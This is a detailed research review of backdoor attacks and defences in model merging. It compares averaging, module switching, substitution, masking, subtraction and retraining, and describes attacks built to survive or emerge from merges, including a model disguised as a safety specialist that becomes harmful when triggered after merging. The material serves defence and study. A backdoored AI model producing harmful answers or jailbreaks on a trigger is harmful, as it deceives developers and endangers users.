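When two BadNet models with opposite targets were merged, switching gave a less lopsided result than averaging. The ASR of the "negative" backdoor was 38.7% with switching, down from 78.0% with averaging, but the ASR of the "positive" one rose from 2.4% to 16.0%. On CIFAR-10, merging a BadNet model and a BATT model with different target classes gave a mean ASR of just under 10% with both methods.

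A switching strategy depends only on how a network is laid out, so the one for RoBERTa-large also fits other models with 24 layers and the same six modules in each. Li and colleagues applied it unchanged to BERT-large and to DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative, both trained on SST-2:

| Merged models | BERT-large | DeBERTa-v3-large |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet + InsertSent | 50.2 → 38.9% | 26.3 → 22.8% |
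| BadNet + LWS | 69.9 → 67.6% | 71.5 → 60.8% |
| BadNet + Hidden-Killer | 50.3 → 44.1% | 43.9 → 31.8% |

Switching beat averaging in all six merges, but by 7 to 9 points on average, compared with 15 for the same pairs on RoBERTa. All six merges include BadNet, the attack against which switching most consistently made large gains, so they don't show whether its weakness against Hidden-Killer also carries over.

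Reusing the strategy also saves computing time. The evolutionary search for a strategy takes 2.6 hours on one desktop processor for two models and 4.3 hours for four, but a defender needs to run it only once per architecture and can use a published strategy table instead. After that, a merge takes 16 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for averaging.

### What the remaining success rates mean in use

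Of the 30 switched text models, seven had a mean ASR below 20%, 21 were between 20% and 60%, and two were above 60%. Switching modules between two models therefore usually weakens the backdoor without making the model safe.

Suppose a website uses such a classifier to block abusive posts, and an attacker's trigger gets 40% of them through. The attacker can reword a blocked post and try again. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance, at least one of three posts would get through 78% of the time. Even at 20%, at least one of ten would get through 89% of the time. A low ASR protects better against an attacker who has only one attempt or whose failures alert the site.

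An attack success rate (ASR) includes ordinary errors that a benign model would also make. On SST-2, Hidden-Killer's ASR after switching with a benign model is 25.5%, only 9 points above its benign baseline of 16.5%. On AG News, BadNet's ASR after the same kind of merge is 46.4%, and almost all of that is due to the backdoor because the baselines are all below 2%. Averaged over the three text datasets, about 40% of BadNet's effect above the baseline remained after switching, compared with 58% after weight averaging.

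Ordinary testing would not reveal the 46.4% backdoor in the AG News model, because the model's clean accuracy is 95.4%, the same as that of a model nobody attacked.

### Limits of the tests

Li and colleagues tested only classifiers, and say that backdoors in generative models work in notably different ways. Any two models with the same layout can swap modules, but the method's selection step relies on a fixed list of classes, checking each in turn for signs that it is an attacker's target. A chatbot has no such list because its output can be any text, and an attacker might want it to produce an insult, insecure code or a refusal.

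A version for text generation would therefore need another way to choose between the two candidates from each pair, which can have very different ASRs. It might also need a new strategy, because the existing table does not cover all the modules in Llama and similar models, which have three feed-forward matrices in each layer where RoBERTa has two.

The tests also leave out some situations in which averaging has been tested. In every merge, both models had learned from versions of the same dataset. Arora and colleagues found that averaging could fail almost completely when the other model was trained on a different dataset, and there are no comparable results for switching. Li and colleagues tested only backdoors planted through training data, whereas Arora and colleagues tried one weight-poisoning attack. The text models in the switching tests all have fewer than half a billion weights, while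 Arora and colleagues tested averaging on models with seven billion.

### Who has checked the results

The evidence for both methods comes largely from the same people. Arora, He, Dras and Xu wrote the averaging paper and co-wrote the switching paper, which Li led. This overlap probably made the comparison fairer, because they knew averaging well and had no reason to make it look bad. But no independent group appears to have repeated the switching experiments or compared the two methods on its own models.

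Related work does not provide an independent comparison of module switching with averaging. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2025) also replaces modules in a backdoored model, but Li, He and Xu worked on both that paper and the module-switching paper. *Lethe*, from an outside group (Chen and colleagues), compares its method with 16 earlier defences in a table that includes neither averaging nor switching. *From Parameters to Feature Space*, also from an outside group, tests averaging as one way of merging, but its list of rival defences does not include switching. It also merges image models trained for different tasks, a setting for which Li and colleagues did not design their method.

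A replication would not take many resources. Li and colleagues have released their code, and most of the compute would go to training the source models. The most useful additions would be more pairs at a 1% poisoning rate and more merges without BadNet or InsertSent, because module switching's published advantage over averaging disappears under those conditions.

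## What other ways of combining models remove backdoors?

A defender who still has some of the poisoned training data can work out which modules the backdoor depends on and replace only those. On text classifiers, this usually brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to the benign baseline and requires only one other model. Merging models that do different tasks is harder, because each model's skill has to survive and a trigger aimed at one task can disturb the others. The best results for such merges come from training an extra model to counteract the backdoor, but they cover only image classifiers.

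### Replacing only the modules the attack needs

In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong and colleagues (not the Tong who wrote *BadJudge*) try to save one suspect model by replacing modules in it with modules from a proxy, a second model for a similar task. They call the method guided module substitution.

Their defender could be a company that trained a classifier on data from an untrusted source and discovered the backdoor only after release. The company still has the training data, or at least 1% of it, but knows neither the trigger nor which examples are poisoned. It uses a random sample of this data as a substitute for clean data, which is reasonable if poisoned examples are a minority. As a substitute for poisoned data, it uses the examples that the suspect model labels most confidently, because backdoored models tend to be especially confident when the trigger is present.

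The defender then gives each mixture of the two models a score:

score = (1 − α) Δasr + α (1 − Δacc)

Here Δasr is how far the ASR falls compared with the suspect model, and Δacc is how far clean accuracy falls, both estimated from the two samples. With the default α of 0.4, a one-point fall in ASR counts 1.5 times as much as a one-point fall in accuracy.

Putting the final test results for LWS on SST-2 into the formula shows that a large drop in ASR raises the score even when accuracy falls. The untouched suspect model (98.0% ASR, 95.4% accuracy) scores 0.400, and its average with the proxy (58.8% and 94.8%) scores 0.633. The proxy alone (10.8% and 89.1%) scores 0.898, and the mixture that the method found (9.7% and 91.7%) scores 0.915.

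RoBERTa-large has 144 modules, far too many for the defender to try every mixture. Instead, the search starts with every module replaced by the proxy's version, then restores some of the suspect model's modules. Each step can restore a whole layer or one type of module in every layer, such as all the query matrices. The search keeps whichever change scores best and stops after five steps without a new best score. The modules that stay replaced always form a block, such as three types of module in layers 7 to 9. The search takes fewer than 500 trials, or about four minutes on one GPU.

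LWS, which swaps words for synonyms, is the most interesting test because module switching hardly weakened it. Each proxy in this table learned from a different dataset than the suspect model did:

| Suspect's data (proxy's data) | ASR, averaging | ASR, guided substitution | Benign baseline | Accuracy, suspect | Accuracy, proxy | Accuracy, guided substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (IMDB) | 58.8% | 9.7% | 12.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% | 91.7% |
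| OLID (abusive tweets) | 63.1% | 52.2% | 45.6% | 85.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| MNLI (SNLI, also sentence pairs) | 77.9% | 14.0% | 26.4% | 89.0% | 84.1% | 86.5% |
| AG News (BBC News) | 78.0% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 94.5% | 70.2% | 91.7% |

Guided substitution was close to or below the baseline on every dataset except OLID, where it was still 7 points above. On SST-2, module switching with a benign partner had left LWS at 39.0%, even though the partner was trained on the same dataset as the suspect model.

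The method also worked on language models with seven billion weights, where it replaced LoRA adapters instead of full modules. On SST-2, the LWS attack's success rate fell from almost 99% to 12.2% on Llama-2, 3.8% on Mistral and 16.4% on Qwen-2.5, while accuracy fell by four to seven points. SST-2 is a labelling task, like those used in the earlier tests of averaging on such models.

### How good does the proxy have to be?

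All the proxies in the table were clean, and on three of the four datasets they did nearly as well alone as in the mixture. On SST-2, using the IMDB model alone would have given an ASR of 10.8% and accuracy less than three points below the mixture's. On OLID, the mixture was no more accurate than the proxy. The mixture was much better than either model only on AG News, because the BBC News proxy was inaccurate and the suspect model, though accurate, was unsafe.

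A defender rarely knows that a proxy is clean, so Tong and colleagues also tested backdoored proxies. For a suspect model with a BadNet backdoor, a Hidden-Killer proxy reduced BadNet's success rate to 4.5% and kept accuracy at 95.4%. A BadNet proxy with different trigger words reduced the success rate to 6.9%, but accuracy fell to 87.8%. A BadNet proxy with the same trigger left the success rate at 100%, since every replacement module contained the same backdoor.

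These figures cover only the suspect model's backdoor. The search looks for poisoned examples in the suspect model's training data and does not test for the proxy's backdoor. The model repaired with Hidden-Killer modules might therefore still respond to Hidden-Killer's trigger. The module-switching tests were stricter in this respect, because they averaged the success rates of both attacks.

The data does not have to be very clean. On AG News the method still worked when 70% of the supposedly clean sample was poisoned, though at 80% the ASR jumped to 99.8%. On SST-2 it still worked at 90%, but accuracy was 89.1%, the same as the IMDB proxy's, so the search may have just returned the proxy.

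The choice between guided substitution and module switching depends mainly on whether the defender has this data. Li and colleagues' module switching works without it, but a switching strategy based only on the architecture cannot account for where a particular backdoor is. Guided substitution needs a new search for each suspect model and evidence about the attack, which is probably why it works so much better against LWS. Someone who has only downloaded a model could use guided substitution if people had reported enough inputs that the model got wrong.

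### When the merged models do different jobs

Developers also often merge models to get one model that can do several tasks. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six versions of the image model CLIP, each trained on a different task, such as recognising handwritten digits, house numbers, car models or textures. Two of them, trained on the satellite-image datasets RESISC45 and EuroSAT, had backdoors.

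Averaging all six models left the ASR at 86.2% on RESISC45 and 100% on EuroSAT. Averaging six models had lowered the ASR of most text backdoors almost to the baseline, but those models were all trained for the same task, so they mostly predicted the same correct label. Models trained for other tasks predict that label less strongly, so averaging weakens the correct prediction along with the backdoor. Accuracy on RESISC45 fell from 89.0% to 73.0%.

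The triggers also affected tasks whose models were clean. On house numbers, the ASR was 36.2% for the clean model alone and 73.2% for the average of all six models. On handwritten digits it rose from 20.8% to 36.1%, while on cars it stayed below 3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the tasks share some of the weights, and that a backdoor in those weights affects all of those tasks. They call this backdoor transfer, but Pawlak and colleagues use that phrase for one backdoor strengthening another.

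*From Parameters to Feature Space* reports a similar spread under BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging. The researchers measured how often adding the trigger changed a model's prediction on tasks the attacker was not targeting, whatever the new prediction was. They report an average of 55.6% for the separate models and 69.6% after merging. However, the five figures for the separate models in their table average 50.8%, and the 55.6% seems to include a figure from a different version of the attack.

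One of those five tasks belongs to the attacker's model. For the four clean models, the average rose from 45% to 70%, and on German traffic signs it rose from 49.5% to 91.6%. With LoBAM, an attack of the same kind that needs fewer resources, the published average over all five tasks rose from 40.0% to 59.0%. Under BadMerging, the average over another set of six tasks rose from 32.3% to 88.1%.

Some of this may be due to fragility rather than a spreading backdoor. Merging lowered accuracy on the traffic signs from 94.3% to 43.1%, and a model this inaccurate may change its answer after any disturbance to the input. Separating the two effects would require adding the same triggers to the inputs of a merge of six clean models.

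### Masking out suspicious changes

Yang and colleagues designed a merging method, Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), to keep all the skills and drop the backdoors. The defender needs the pretrained weights and unlabelled images from every task, but no training data and no knowledge of the trigger. The method looks for a part of the task vectors, the "safety-aware subspace", that it can merge safely:

1. It chooses how much of each task vector to include, so that the merged model labels ordinary images as confidently as possible.
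2. For each task it computes a perturbation of the images that disturbs the model, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. Earlier work had found that such perturbations affect a backdoored model's features in much the same way as the real trigger does.
3. It adjusts two masks over the task vectors. One removes changes that make the tasks interfere with one another, and the other removes changes that make the model sensitive to the perturbations.
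4. After repeating these steps, it resets the masked weights to their pretrained values and merges what is left.

Compared with the strongest earlier merging method tested, this method lowered the mean ASR over the six tasks from 37.7% to 35.8%, but accuracy was 0.7 points lower. When four of the six models had backdoors, the ASR fell from 44.8% to 36.1%. The six clean models had a mean ASR of 24.8%.

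The results differed sharply between the two satellite tasks, which the means don't show. With two backdoored models, the ASR on RESISC45 was 43.4%, about the same as a clean model's 42.1%, so the method had nearly removed that backdoor. On EuroSAT, the ASR was still 85.6% with two backdoored models and 82.6% with four. The EuroSAT backdoor may have survived because the method rewards confident predictions without checking them against labels, and a backdoored model can assign very high confidence to the attacker's answer.

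Adding clean models for the same tasks lowered the ASR more than the masks did. When Yang and colleagues added a clean model trained on the same task for each of the two backdoored models, the mean ASR under DAM fell from 35.8% to 24.5%, the level of the clean models. Removing the backdoor mask from the original six-model merge raised the ASR by only 1.9 points.

### Subtracting a backdoor the defender made

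Another approach starts from the idea that different backdoors have something in common. Pawlak and colleagues plant a simple backdoor of their own, triggered by a white square, in a model trained on any convenient dataset. They also train a clean model on the same data. The difference between the two is a backdoor vector, and they subtract it from the merged model:

θ_repaired = θ_merged − λ (θ_square − θ_clean)

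where λ sets the strength of the subtraction. If the unknown backdoor overlaps with the white-square backdoor, subtracting one should weaken the other.

Pawlak and colleagues tested this on merges of ten models for the same task, one of which had a backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* includes the method as a rival in its merges of six different tasks:

| Test | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
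|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, CIFAR-100, BadMerging | 27.3% | 20.7% | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Ten models, ImageNet-100, BadMerging | 84.0% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| Six tasks, BadMerging | 98.4% | 64.2% | 63.6% | 42.9% |
| Six tasks, LoBAM | 86.1% | 8.6% | 58.4% | 38.8% |

The two groups roughly agree that subtraction cuts BadMerging's success rate by between a fifth and a third. Two thirds of triggered ImageNet-100 images still fooled the repaired model, though Pawlak and colleagues describe the defence as effective even when the threat is unknown. Against a strengthened version of the attack, the defence reduced the success rate on that dataset only from 99.99% to 99.83%.

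Subtraction lowered accuracy by less than one point in the ten-model tests and by about 21 points in the six-task BadMerging test. These results can both be right, because in a merge of ten models for one task, nine clean models reinforce the skill that subtraction damages, while in the six-task merge each skill comes from a single model. Pawlak and colleagues note that clean task vectors make up for some of the loss. In the six-task tests, the researchers also chose a subtraction strength of λ = 2.0 as the best balance. A weaker subtraction would presumably have lowered accuracy less and left more of the backdoor.

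BadMerging's trigger exploits weaknesses already in the pretrained model, so it fooled even a clean model for the target task, car recognition, 79.3% of the time. Subtraction brought the attack's success rate on the merged model down to 64.2%, which is below that baseline but still too high to count as protection.

A larger collection of known backdoors might match more unknown ones. *Plato's Form* (2026) proposes a service that would use a pool of backdoor vectors from many attacks to repair language models that people submit. The pool would also help diagnose backdoors, because the two attacks analysed in the paper produced stronger backdoor signals than a clean model did, although the strength varied.

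### Training a model to counteract the backdoor

*From Parameters to Feature Space* proposes Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), in which the defender trains a seventh model and merges it with the other six. The defender needs the pretrained weights and some labelled images, which can come from unrelated tasks. The tests used 10,000 ImageNet images.

LFPM first learns a substitute for the trigger. CLIP turns each image into 512 numbers, called features, and LFPM finds 16 directions among these features that the merged model does not need for classifying ordinary images. It then learns an addition to the input, called a visual prompt, that moves the features strongly along those directions and leaves the others unchanged. The reasoning is that a trigger has to change the features without erasing what the image shows.

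Next, the defender trains the new model to label the ImageNet images correctly with and without the prompt. During this training, the method blends the new model's features with those of the backdoored merge and requires the blend to give correct labels too. This is a cheap rehearsal for the final step, because blending the models' weights has roughly the same effect as blending their features. The final step is an ordinary merge:

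θ_repaired = θ₀ + (1 − α) Δθ_merged + α Δθ_new

with α = 0.5 against BadMerging and 0.8 against LoBAM.

Against BadMerging, this lowered the ASR on the target task from 98.4% to 0.5%, and the share of predictions on other tasks that the trigger changed from 69.6% to 9.9%. Average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 58.7%, a small loss given that half of the repaired model's task vector comes from a model that was not trained on the six tasks. When two of the six models carried different backdoors, their mean ASR fell from 91.9% to 5.3%.

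The researchers also designed an attack against their own method. It makes the features of triggered images resemble those of ordinary images from the target class, so the two are harder to separate. LFPM still reduced the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 2.4%.

Much of the protection seems to come from the stand-in trigger. When the fine-tuning method of Min and colleagues used the same prompt, it reduced BadMerging's success rate to 4.4%, but accuracy fell to 46.7%. LFPM's training method therefore mainly helped preserve the model's skills. Against LoBAM, LFPM's accuracy was only slightly higher (54.5% compared with 52.2%), and both methods kept the attack's success rate below 4%. All these tests used CLIP image classifiers, and finding a stand-in trigger for a language model may be a different problem.

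### When is a second model worth having?

A defender with clean data could also repair the suspect model without merging it, but fine-tuning, the most obvious method, often leaves the backdoor in place. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) explains that a backdoor does little harm on clean inputs, so brief training on clean data does little to remove it.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) found the same problem in retrievers, the models that pick documents for an AI search system. The researchers fine-tuned backdoored retrievers on 27,500 clean examples. In another test, they deleted the smallest 30% of the weights and then fine-tuned for 5 to 30 passes over the data. After either repair, the search system still did much worse on triggered questions than on clean ones, and longer training did not reliably help.

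Pruning can also destroy the model. Tong and colleagues tried a method that removes suspicious attention heads, and on SST-2 the ASR was 0% for all four attacks. But accuracy was 50.9%, exactly what a model would score by answering "positive" to every review. Such a model would also have an ASR of 0%, because it would never give the attacker's "negative" label.

*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) reports that the clean data must also resemble the model's training data. It proposes learning a transformation of the available images that makes the suspect model classify them correctly, then using the transformed images for the repair. This could help someone who has downloaded a model and can only guess at what it was trained on.

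Some newer single-model methods look much stronger. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. The defender hides selected parts of each training image, has the compromised model answer again, and fine-tunes it on the new answers. This brought the ASR below 1% and changed performance on clean inputs by less than 2%. Hiding nothing or hiding random parts left the ASR at 88% or more, so the method depends on hiding the right parts. It also needs the original training data.

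*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) takes a route closer to merging. The defender fine-tunes the pretrained weights on a small clean dataset to see in which directions harmless training moves them. The method then compares these with the main directions in which the suspect model moved, and treats any that differ by more than a chosen angle as hijacked. With the hijacked directions as the columns of a matrix D, the repair is

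W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ

where ΔW is the suspect weights minus the pretrained ones. This deletes the part of the change that lies along the hijacked directions. It counts as a single-model repair because the defender downloads only one fine-tuned model, but the comparison still relies on a second one that the defender trains.

A downloaded second model has a skill that someone else has already trained, so it can replace what pruning, masking and projection would only delete. It is therefore most valuable to a defender with little data or computing power. Such models are easy to find for popular tasks. Tong and colleagues counted 262 BERT-base models on Hugging Face trained on SST-2 alone.

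As with averaging, merging with a model is pointless if that model is known to be clean and is good enough to use alone. When merging models for different tasks, adding a clean model for the same task as the suspect one helped more than DAM's backdoor mask. A defender who cannot find such a model would do better to train an extra model with LFPM.

The table compares what each method requires, with averaging and module switching included for reference. The times are for RoBERTa-large.

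| Method | Models needed | Data needed | Trusted reference | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Two or more for the same task, preferably more | None | None | 10 seconds |
| Module switching | Two or more for the same task | 20 to 50 clean examples per class | None | One search of 2.6 hours or more per architecture, then 16 seconds |
| Guided substitution | The suspect model and one proxy for a similar task | At least 1% of the suspect model's training data, poisoned examples included | None, but the proxy must not share the backdoor | 4 minutes on one GPU |
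| DAM | One for each task | Unlabelled images from every task | Pretrained weights | Repeated training of two masks and a perturbation per task |
| Vector subtraction | The merged model | A labelled dataset for any task | Pretrained weights | Training of two models, one clean and one backdoored |
| LFPM | The merged model | 10,000 labelled images from any task | Pretrained weights | Training of a prompt and one extra model, five passes each |
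| Projection | The suspect model | A small clean dataset | Pretrained weights | One short fine-tuning run |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | The suspect model | Clean data similar to the training data | None | 5 to 30 passes in the retriever tests |

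## Can an attacker build a backdoor that survives merging?

Researchers have built backdoors that survive a merge and others that appear only after one. Most of the tests that support merging as a defence cover neither kind. Arora and colleagues and Li and colleagues mainly used attacks designed for models that the victim runs unmodified, so those attacks did nothing to counter the dilution that merging causes.

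### The precedent in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data. Each sends a server its changes to the weights, called an update, and the server averages the updates. With ten participants, averaging shrinks an attacker's update to a tenth of its size. The attacker can cancel this reduction by multiplying the update by ten before sending it.

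The server can defend against this by scaling down any update that exceeds a size limit. No participant can then dominate the average, though a harmful update within the limit still enters it. Someone who merges downloaded models could set a similar limit, because the length of a task vector is easy to compute.

An attacker who uploads a model for merging knows less than an attacker in federated learning, who, as *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) points out, can have access to the shared task and to information about the other participants' updates. The uploader does not know which models the victim will choose, which merging rule the victim will use or how much weight each model will get.

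### Backdoors that persist after merging

Zhang, Chi and colleagues first confirmed that merging weakens existing attacks. They merged six CLIP image classifiers for different tasks, one of them malicious, under five merging rules. Four existing patch attacks had success rates of 89% to 100% before merging and at most 28.3% afterwards. Yang and colleagues found that a similar merge weakened the backdoor much less, so the outcome also depends on the tasks and the backdoor. Zhang, Chi and colleagues' new attack, BadMerging, succeeded at least 96.7% of the time under every rule.

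The case for dilution assumes that clean partners ignore the trigger. BadMerging defeats this assumption, because its trigger exploits weaknesses in the pretrained model that all the partners share. In the earlier made-up example, the trigger adds 8 points to the wrong label in the attacker's model and nothing in the others. Suppose it also adds 4 points in every clean partner. An average of n models then adds

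(8 + 4(n − 1)) / n = 4 + 4/n

points. This is always more than the correct label's lead of 3, so the attack works however many models join.

The attacker can also target a task that someone else contributed. In one test, the malicious model's own task was CIFAR-100 and the road-sign model was clean, yet the merged model labelled 92.9% to 99.1% of road-sign images containing the trigger as "stop sign". Its average accuracy on clean images was 76.6%, within 0.1 percentage points of a merge of only clean models.

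Adding models for other tasks lowered BadMerging's attack success rate only slightly, from 100% with two models to 92.5% with eight. These merges used task arithmetic, which multiplies each task vector by a chosen weight and adds up the results. The weight was 0.3 regardless of the number of models, so the eight-model merge kept more than twice as much of the attacker's change as a plain average would.

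Pawlak and colleagues test plain averaging more closely, merging ten models with a weight of 0.1 each. All ten models do the same task, which the researchers consider harder for an attacker. BadMerging still succeeded up to 84.0% of the time before any repair. The researchers also strengthened an ordinary patch backdoor until it survived such a merge.

*LoBAM* (2024) is designed for attackers who have only enough compute for LoRA fine-tuning, a setting where earlier merging attacks failed. It amplifies the malicious part of the weight change, much as an attacker in federated learning might send an oversized update. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, it succeeded 86.1% of the time when the merge had no defense.

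Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, built a language model that passes on its backdoor when a victim merges it with others, and report that the attack also works on merges with real published models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026, not the group behind *Lethe*), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, found the attack less reliable when they adapted it to make models answer harmful requests. On Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, the adapted attack succeeded 72.5% to 93.3% of the time in two-model merges. With three models, it reached 91.7% under TIES but less than 7% under task arithmetic and DARE. This fits the earlier explanation that TIES can preserve large changes found in only one model.

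*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attack that can plant a backdoor in a merged chat model using one malicious model and no knowledge of the victim's merge. The researchers say earlier attacks do poorly on chat models partly because a small disturbance early in an answer can throw off everything that follows. In tests on more than 170 merged language models under six merging rules, they report raising the success rate of backdoors from 20% to 100%. They also report raising the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, from 20% to 80%.

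### Backdoors that appear only after merging

In a merging-conditional attack, each model behaves acceptably alone and only the merged model is harmful, so testing every model before merging does not reveal the attack. A defender who merges these models to remove backdoors therefore produces a harmful model.

MergeBackdoor (2025) combines several apparently harmless models into a backdoored one. According to Chen and colleagues, the attack requires the attacker to control every specialised model in the merge, so it only works on victims who pick all of them from the same attacker.

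TrojanMerge, described in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026), also requires control of both models in a pair. (This Li did not lead the module-switching work.) Tests covered Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The merged models gave harmful answers to 71.9% to 85.4% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for merges of the unmodified models. Where the paper doesn't specify the merge settings, it reports results from the settings that produced the most harmful answers, so a victim's own merge might be less dangerous.

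TrojanMerge has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the strict sense, and an ordinary safety test of the merged model would expose it. The source models are also less safe than the researchers suggest, and a defender who compared them with the originals would have noticed the difference. One modified Llama 2 model gave harmful answers 26.3% of the time, up from 3.1% before modification, and one modified Llama 3 model did so 23.3% of the time, up from 1.0%.

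The attack that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026 is harder to detect. It needs only one malicious model and a trigger, and the attacker does not know which other models will be merged or which merging rule will be used. Chen and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B with 120 harmful requests, and counted a request as answered if the response contained no standard refusal phrase. Before merging, the malicious model refused every request, with or without the trigger. After it was merged with one or two ordinary models, the merged model answered 85.8% to 95.8% of the triggered requests.

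An answer that avoids refusal phrases may still be useless to the attacker. When GPT-5.4 judged whether the content was harmful, the success rates were lower but still high, at 71.7% to 85.8%.

The attacker presents the malicious model as a safety specialist, and it performs like one on ordinary measures. Adding it to a merge of Llama models for coding and multilingual work raised the safety score from 73.8% to 83.3% but lowered the coding score from 78.3% to 71.6%. A developer who tested only requests without the trigger might accept the lower coding score for a model that seemed safer.

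Chen and colleagues explain the attack geometrically. Every possible set of weights is a point in a space, and the model refuses triggered requests in one region of that space. The attacker's model lies inside this region but near its edge, and merging pushes it across. If merging can move the weights by a distance of at most ρ, the attacker's model must lie within ρ of the edge, because a model any deeper would still be inside the region after merging. The attack therefore depends on a position that is easily disturbed, which gives defenders a chance to stop it.

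### How many models does it take to stop the one-sided attack?

Chen and colleagues also tested plain averaging as a defence against their own attack. The table compares the results with merges in which every task vector keeps its full weight.

| Models merged | Average, with trigger | Full weight, with trigger | Full weight, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7% | 95.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 95.0% | 0% |
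| 4 | 16.7% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 95.0% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 0% | 93.3% | 92.5% |

Under averaging, the ASR rises from zero for the malicious model alone to 91.7% with one partner, then falls back to zero with five. Averaging only two or three models is worse than not merging. The ASR falls sharply when the attacker's share drops from a third to a quarter, which is consistent with the backdoor needing a minimum share to work.

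The full-weight merges show that adding models protects against the backdoor only if it reduces the attacker's share. Developers who merge models to combine their skills often use fixed weights, which would not give them this protection. With six or seven models at full weight, the merged model also began to answer harmful requests that had no trigger.

The zeros in the averaging column are encouraging but limited evidence. If the researchers used the same 120 requests as in their other tests, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. They also did not design the attack to work with a small share of the weight, and they say an attacker might be able to strengthen it. BadMerging succeeded in ten-model averages, so some attacks can work with a tenth of the weight.

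Few defenders have six homologous models from independent sources that do the same job. Popular chat models have many descendants, and Chen and colleagues count more than 160 merged derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone. But merged derivatives may share parents, so a backdoor in one parent could reach several of them.

The partners in this test included a coding model and a legal one, and averaging dilutes their specialised skills as well as the backdoor. Chen and colleagues report only attack success rates for these averages, so it is unclear how much of those skills remained.

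### An attacker who knows the switching strategy

Module switching has a weakness that averaging does not. An attacker who reads a published strategy table can see which modules of the malicious model are likely to end up in the merged model and concentrate the backdoor in them. The attacker cannot be certain which modules will be used, because the defender still chooses between two mirror-image candidates.

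To test this case, Li and colleagues adapted a BadNet model to their main strategy (strategy 1) and merged it with an ordinary InsertSent model on SST-2. The defender used one of two other strategies, found by searches with different random seeds. The last column shows the mean over both attacks.

| Merging method | BadNet ASR, ordinary attacker | BadNet ASR, adapted attacker | Mean ASR, adapted attacker |
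|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 56.3% | 59.8% | 34.5% |
| Strategy 1 | 36.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Strategy 2 | 39.0% | 21.3% | 14.3% |
| Strategy 3 | 39.4% | 57.5% | 31.5% |

Against the adapted backdoor, strategy 2 did well, but strategy 3 lost nearly all its advantage over averaging. One pair of models is too few to show which result is typical. The result for strategy 1 is missing, which matters most to someone who uses the published table, because the attacker prepared for that table.

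A defender can avoid this situation by running a new search and keeping the result private. Li and colleagues point out that their three strategies all agree at only 10 of 144 module positions, which still means that two of the tables agree at 38% of positions on average. Swapping the two source models in one table raises this to 62%, and the defender considers both versions. Random tables would agree at 50%, so a new search does not guarantee an unusually different table.

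Li and colleagues also tried Adaptive-Patch, an image attack that is harder to defend against than a plain patch but not designed for merging. When they merged an Adaptive-Patch model with a BadNet model, switching lowered the mean ASR from 20.9% to 15.2%. With a BATT model, switching and averaging gave about the same ASR, at 5.8% and 5.5%.

The module-switching experiments do not include BadMerging, LoBAM or the merging attacks on language models, and it is hard to predict how switching would perform against them. Modules from a clean partner may not stop BadMerging if the partner also responds to the trigger. Against the one-sided attack, replacing about half of the malicious model's modules might destroy the backdoor, or it might push the model out of the safe region just as averaging does. A useful experiment would apply switching and averaging to the same pairs of models.

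### What defenders can do

The most direct defense is to test the merged model as well as its parts. An ordinary safety test of the merged model would expose TrojanMerge and the version of RogueMerge that makes a model easier to jailbreak. Zhang, He and colleagues acknowledge that testers could measure the weakness the attacker exploits, but add that an attacker could hide it behind a trigger.

For triggered behaviour, Chen and colleagues tried two detectors. BEAT checks whether a request changes how a model responds to a known harmful prompt. It scored 50% to 57% on the malicious models alone, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and 94% to 100% after merging. ConfGuard looks for answers produced with suspiciously high confidence. It caught nothing before merging, but scored 78 to 87 out of 100 on the F1 measure afterwards. Both detectors examine individual requests or answers,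 so they can filter a running system but cannot certify a model in advance unless someone happens to test the trigger.

Defenders can also try to repair the model. Chen and colleagues tested three methods on a merge of their malicious Qwen model and a coding model. Pruning sets the smallest tenth of the weights to zero. Fine-tuning trains the model on 200 examples of safe behaviour. CROW trains the model to keep its internal signals consistent from layer to layer. The table gives the ASR of the merged model.

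| Repair | Merging rule | Repair before merging | Repair after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Task arithmetic | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| None | TIES | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| None | DARE | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Pruning | Task arithmetic | 0% | 25.0% |
| Pruning | TIES | 0% | 81.7% |
| Pruning | DARE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | 94.2% | 25.0% |
| Fine-tuning | TIES | 94.2% | 20.0% |
| Fine-tuning | DARE | 95.0% | 3.3% |
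| CROW | Task arithmetic | 0% | 0% |
| CROW | TIES | 0% | 89.2% |
| CROW | DARE | 0% | 0% |

Pruning and CROW worked best before merging, while fine-tuning worked only after it. Fine-tuning the malicious model before merging activated its backdoor, so that it answered 95.8% of triggered requests even before the merge. A defender would do best to prune the individual models or apply CROW to them, merge them, then test the merged model and fine-tune it if necessary. The results cover only one pair of models, and the researchers do not report how much the repairs harmed other skills.

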